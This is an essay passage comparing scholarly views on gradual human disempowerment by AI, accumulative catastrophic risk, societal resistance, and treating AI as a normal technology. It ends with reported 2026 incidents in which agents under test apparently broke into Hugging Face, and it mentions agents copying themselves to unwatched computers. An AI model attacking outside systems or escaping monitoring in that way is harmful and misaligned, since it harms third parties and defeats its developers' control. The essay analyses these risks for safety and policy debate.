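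The economy depends on people as both workers and consumers. In the United States, payments for labor have made up around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending now accounts for about 70%. A café serves coffee because its customers have money, which most of them earn by working. If AI could do nearly all work more cheaply, both the café and its customers' employers would have reason to replace their staff. Money would then go mainly to the owners of AI systems, and businesses would increasingly produce what those owners and systems demand.

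People might live comfortably for a while on dividends or government payments while losing influence over what the economy produces. In a more extreme case, companies that run AI would outbid people for land and energy, and some people could not afford necessities. An employer who kept people in charge might lose to rivals that handed decisions to AI, as in Dafoe's account of competition, which Kulveit and colleagues cite.

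Ideas have always needed human followers, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems could write, recommend and even consume cultural works, so a harmful idea might spread without benefiting any person. Their small early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text became training data. Models from other companies can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

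Governments depend on people to pay taxes and on staff to carry out orders, which staff can refuse to do. States funded by oil revenue have less need to please their citizens, and the same might be true of a government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies. If that government also used AI for policing and administration, there would be fewer officials who could refuse orders.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy government trying to correct a failing economy could merely move the problem. Suppose the government taxes AI companies and sends everyone a monthly payment. People can then afford food, but the government now supports them instead of being supported by them, so it has less reason to listen to them. If it also regulates AI-made media to protect the public from manipulation, it gains power over what the public hears.

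Even if every AI were well trained and faithfully carried out its owner's instructions, society as a whole could move away from what people want. Better alignment might speed this shift, since companies will give more work to systems they trust.

Developers and lawmakers would still have some influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring AI output that people can understand, limiting AI autonomy in particular fields, taxing AI revenue, and building AI delegates that represent individuals' interests. They expect most limits to be temporary, because each one reduces profit and so gives people a reason to evade it. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also concludes that if AI displaces workers until they can't afford necessities, much of the remedy would have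 to come after AI is developed, through how society integrates it and meets people's needs.

The argument has no direct evidence yet, because it concerns a world where AI can replace people in almost every role. Labor's stable share of output shows that a century of automation did not push people out of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over particular tasks and people moved on to harder ones, while AI could do the harder ones too. They give no probability, but they quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, whose personal estimate is a 50% chance that humanity will gradually hand over control after AGI arrives and go extinct as a result.

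### Small harms and a final shock

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people can lose their influence without any disaster. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a gradual process that ends in disaster. It contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until an event it might once have survived causes a collapse.

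She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Personalized propaganda has made it hard for people to agree on basic facts. Criminals use hacked household devices to attack infrastructure. Governments watch their citizens closely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer trust official information riot. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

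Developers could reduce many of the individual harms, for example by making their systems harder to use for cyberattacks. But a company that tested only its own product might find nothing alarming, because the danger comes from the harms combining. Kasirzadeh therefore proposes that regulators in different sectors share information about signs of growing strain, much as financial regulators look for threats to the whole banking system. Alongside this, she proposes central oversight of the most advanced AI.

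One objection is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected and points to COVID-19, which quickly disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world, but much weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years. Kasirzadeh's argument also needs a reason to think that humanity would fail to rebuild, and this is its least developed step.

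### Whether people would resist

Most people in the scenarios described by Kulveit and Kasirzadeh seem to put up with a great deal. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, calls both accounts essentially deterministic, a charge critics also make against other arguments about AI risk. He credits both with bringing economics and politics into the debate, but objects that they contain only reinforcing feedback, in which each harm makes the next one worse, as when frightened customers withdraw their savings and cause the bank failure they feared. They leave out balancing feedback, which counteracts a change, as a thermostat does when it turns off the heating in a room that gets too warm.

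Jedlička's main example is organized resistance. English textile workers known as the Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Film and television writers in the Writers Guild of America went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks the highly skilled workers now under threat may be better able to organize than earlier workers were. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on AI, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their jobs or independence to it.

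Jedlička also thinks people will react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough people believe AI is about to take over, they may vote for restrictions, sabotage data centers or refuse to use it. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point when such reactions become strong enough to redirect AI's development. A prediction of disempowerment could then lead people to prevent it. Countries would probably also take different paths, since the European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI very differently.

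Kasirzadeh has a partial defense against Jedlička's complaint. Her diagram of accumulating risk zigzags to allow for local recoveries, and she acknowledges that balancing feedback may contain a crisis up to some threshold. Citizens in her scenario object to surveillance and protesters fill the streets, but resistance never works. The citizens' objections only lead the government to watch them more closely. A narrower version of the complaint therefore still holds, because Kasirzadeh doesn't explain why the protesters always lose.

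Kulveit and colleagues expect that a government with advanced AI could predict unrest and stop it early. They also think protest would lose its force. For example, a screenwriters' strike hurts a studio because it needs scripts, but if AI could write them, the studio could wait out the strike at little cost. The Luddites are a poor precedent for successful resistance, and Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of such movements was often short-lived.

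The disagreement is therefore partly about whether people will see the danger while companies and governments still need them, which is when they have the most power to resist. Kulveit and colleagues fear that rapid growth and cheap services will hide the danger. Jedlička can answer that layoffs are easy to notice and that people are already campaigning against AI.

Jedlička accepts that governments might crush a revolt and emerge stronger, and that disempowerment could continue for a long time before any revolt. He also expects that conflicts over AI could turn violent, within countries or between them. His argument gives good reason to reject the idea that a smooth slide into disempowerment is the only possible future, but he does not estimate how often resistance would succeed. Someone who accepts his argument might think gradual disempowerment less likely and war more likely.

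### Whether the model is the right place to look for safety

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are more optimistic about how society will adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because organizations had to learn how to use them. They expect the same delay with AI, especially in hospitals, courts and other places where mistakes can do serious harm. They think most of the risk depends on how people deploy AI and how well society can withstand failures, and that there is time to improve both.

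Narayanan and Kapoor think that making the model safe is often the wrong goal, because harm depends on context. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender will use it to sell shoes or to steal passwords. They would rely more on email filters, secure browsers and trained staff, which also work against criminals who don't use AI. They recommend resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They oppose policies that would confine powerful AI to a few companies, because a single failure could do more damage if everyone depended on a handful of systems.

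Relying on downstream defenses fits part of the evidence on biological risk. Screening DNA orders works whatever model an attacker uses, including one whose developer never filtered its training data. But an email filter that lets through a few fraudulent messages in a thousand is still useful, while a single missed DNA order might be enough to start an epidemic. When one failure could do that much harm, it is sensible to also limit what the model knows.

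Narayanan and Kapoor treat loss of control as a serious engineering problem. They would limit what AI systems can do, monitor them, and let them handle important work only after they have proved reliable on less important work. They expect that more and more human jobs will consist of supervising AI. Kulveit and colleagues predict the opposite because they think, as Gwern also argued, that human supervisors slow a business down. Both sides believe that aligned models are not enough, but they disagree about whether businesses can keep human supervisors and still compete. The answer may depend on the industry. Airlines have to satisfy safety regulators, for example, while a hedge fund may have nobody requiring it to slow down.

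In reply to readers who took "normal" to mean unimportant, Narayanan and Kapoor later wrote that the word describes a technology that people can still control, and that its effects could be enormous and hard to predict. In November 2025 they also published a list of views they shared with Kokotajlo and others behind *AI 2027*. Both sides agreed that alignment remains unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. They also agreed that if a strong form of AGI arrived soon and companies deployed it, it would not be a normal technology. The forecast that AI will spread slowly therefore depends partly on what kind of AI people build.

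### Harm before anyone deploys the system

This account does not easily cover the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's similar incidents in 2026, because they happened during tests. No hospital or bank had decided to use the agents, and no regulator had approved them for a particular job. The people harmed had no part in the decision that exposed them.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that these were failures of ordinary control. Better isolation and monitoring would have helped regardless of the agents' goals. They could add that the victim's defenses mattered, since Hugging Face reported the attack first. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks only alignment matters.

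The developer is still the one who has to act, because an email filter or a sector regulator can't isolate a test environment or decide when to stop a test. Slow adoption elsewhere doesn't help much either, because an AI company can use a new model on its own computers the day training ends.

Resilience also worked at Hugging Face because people could find and repair the damage. It would offer less protection if an agent copied itself to computers nobody was watching, or helped create a virus that spread on its own. A developer can't rely on customers and regulators to catch a danger that appears before they have seen the system, even though most harm may still begin after release, as everyday fraud does.
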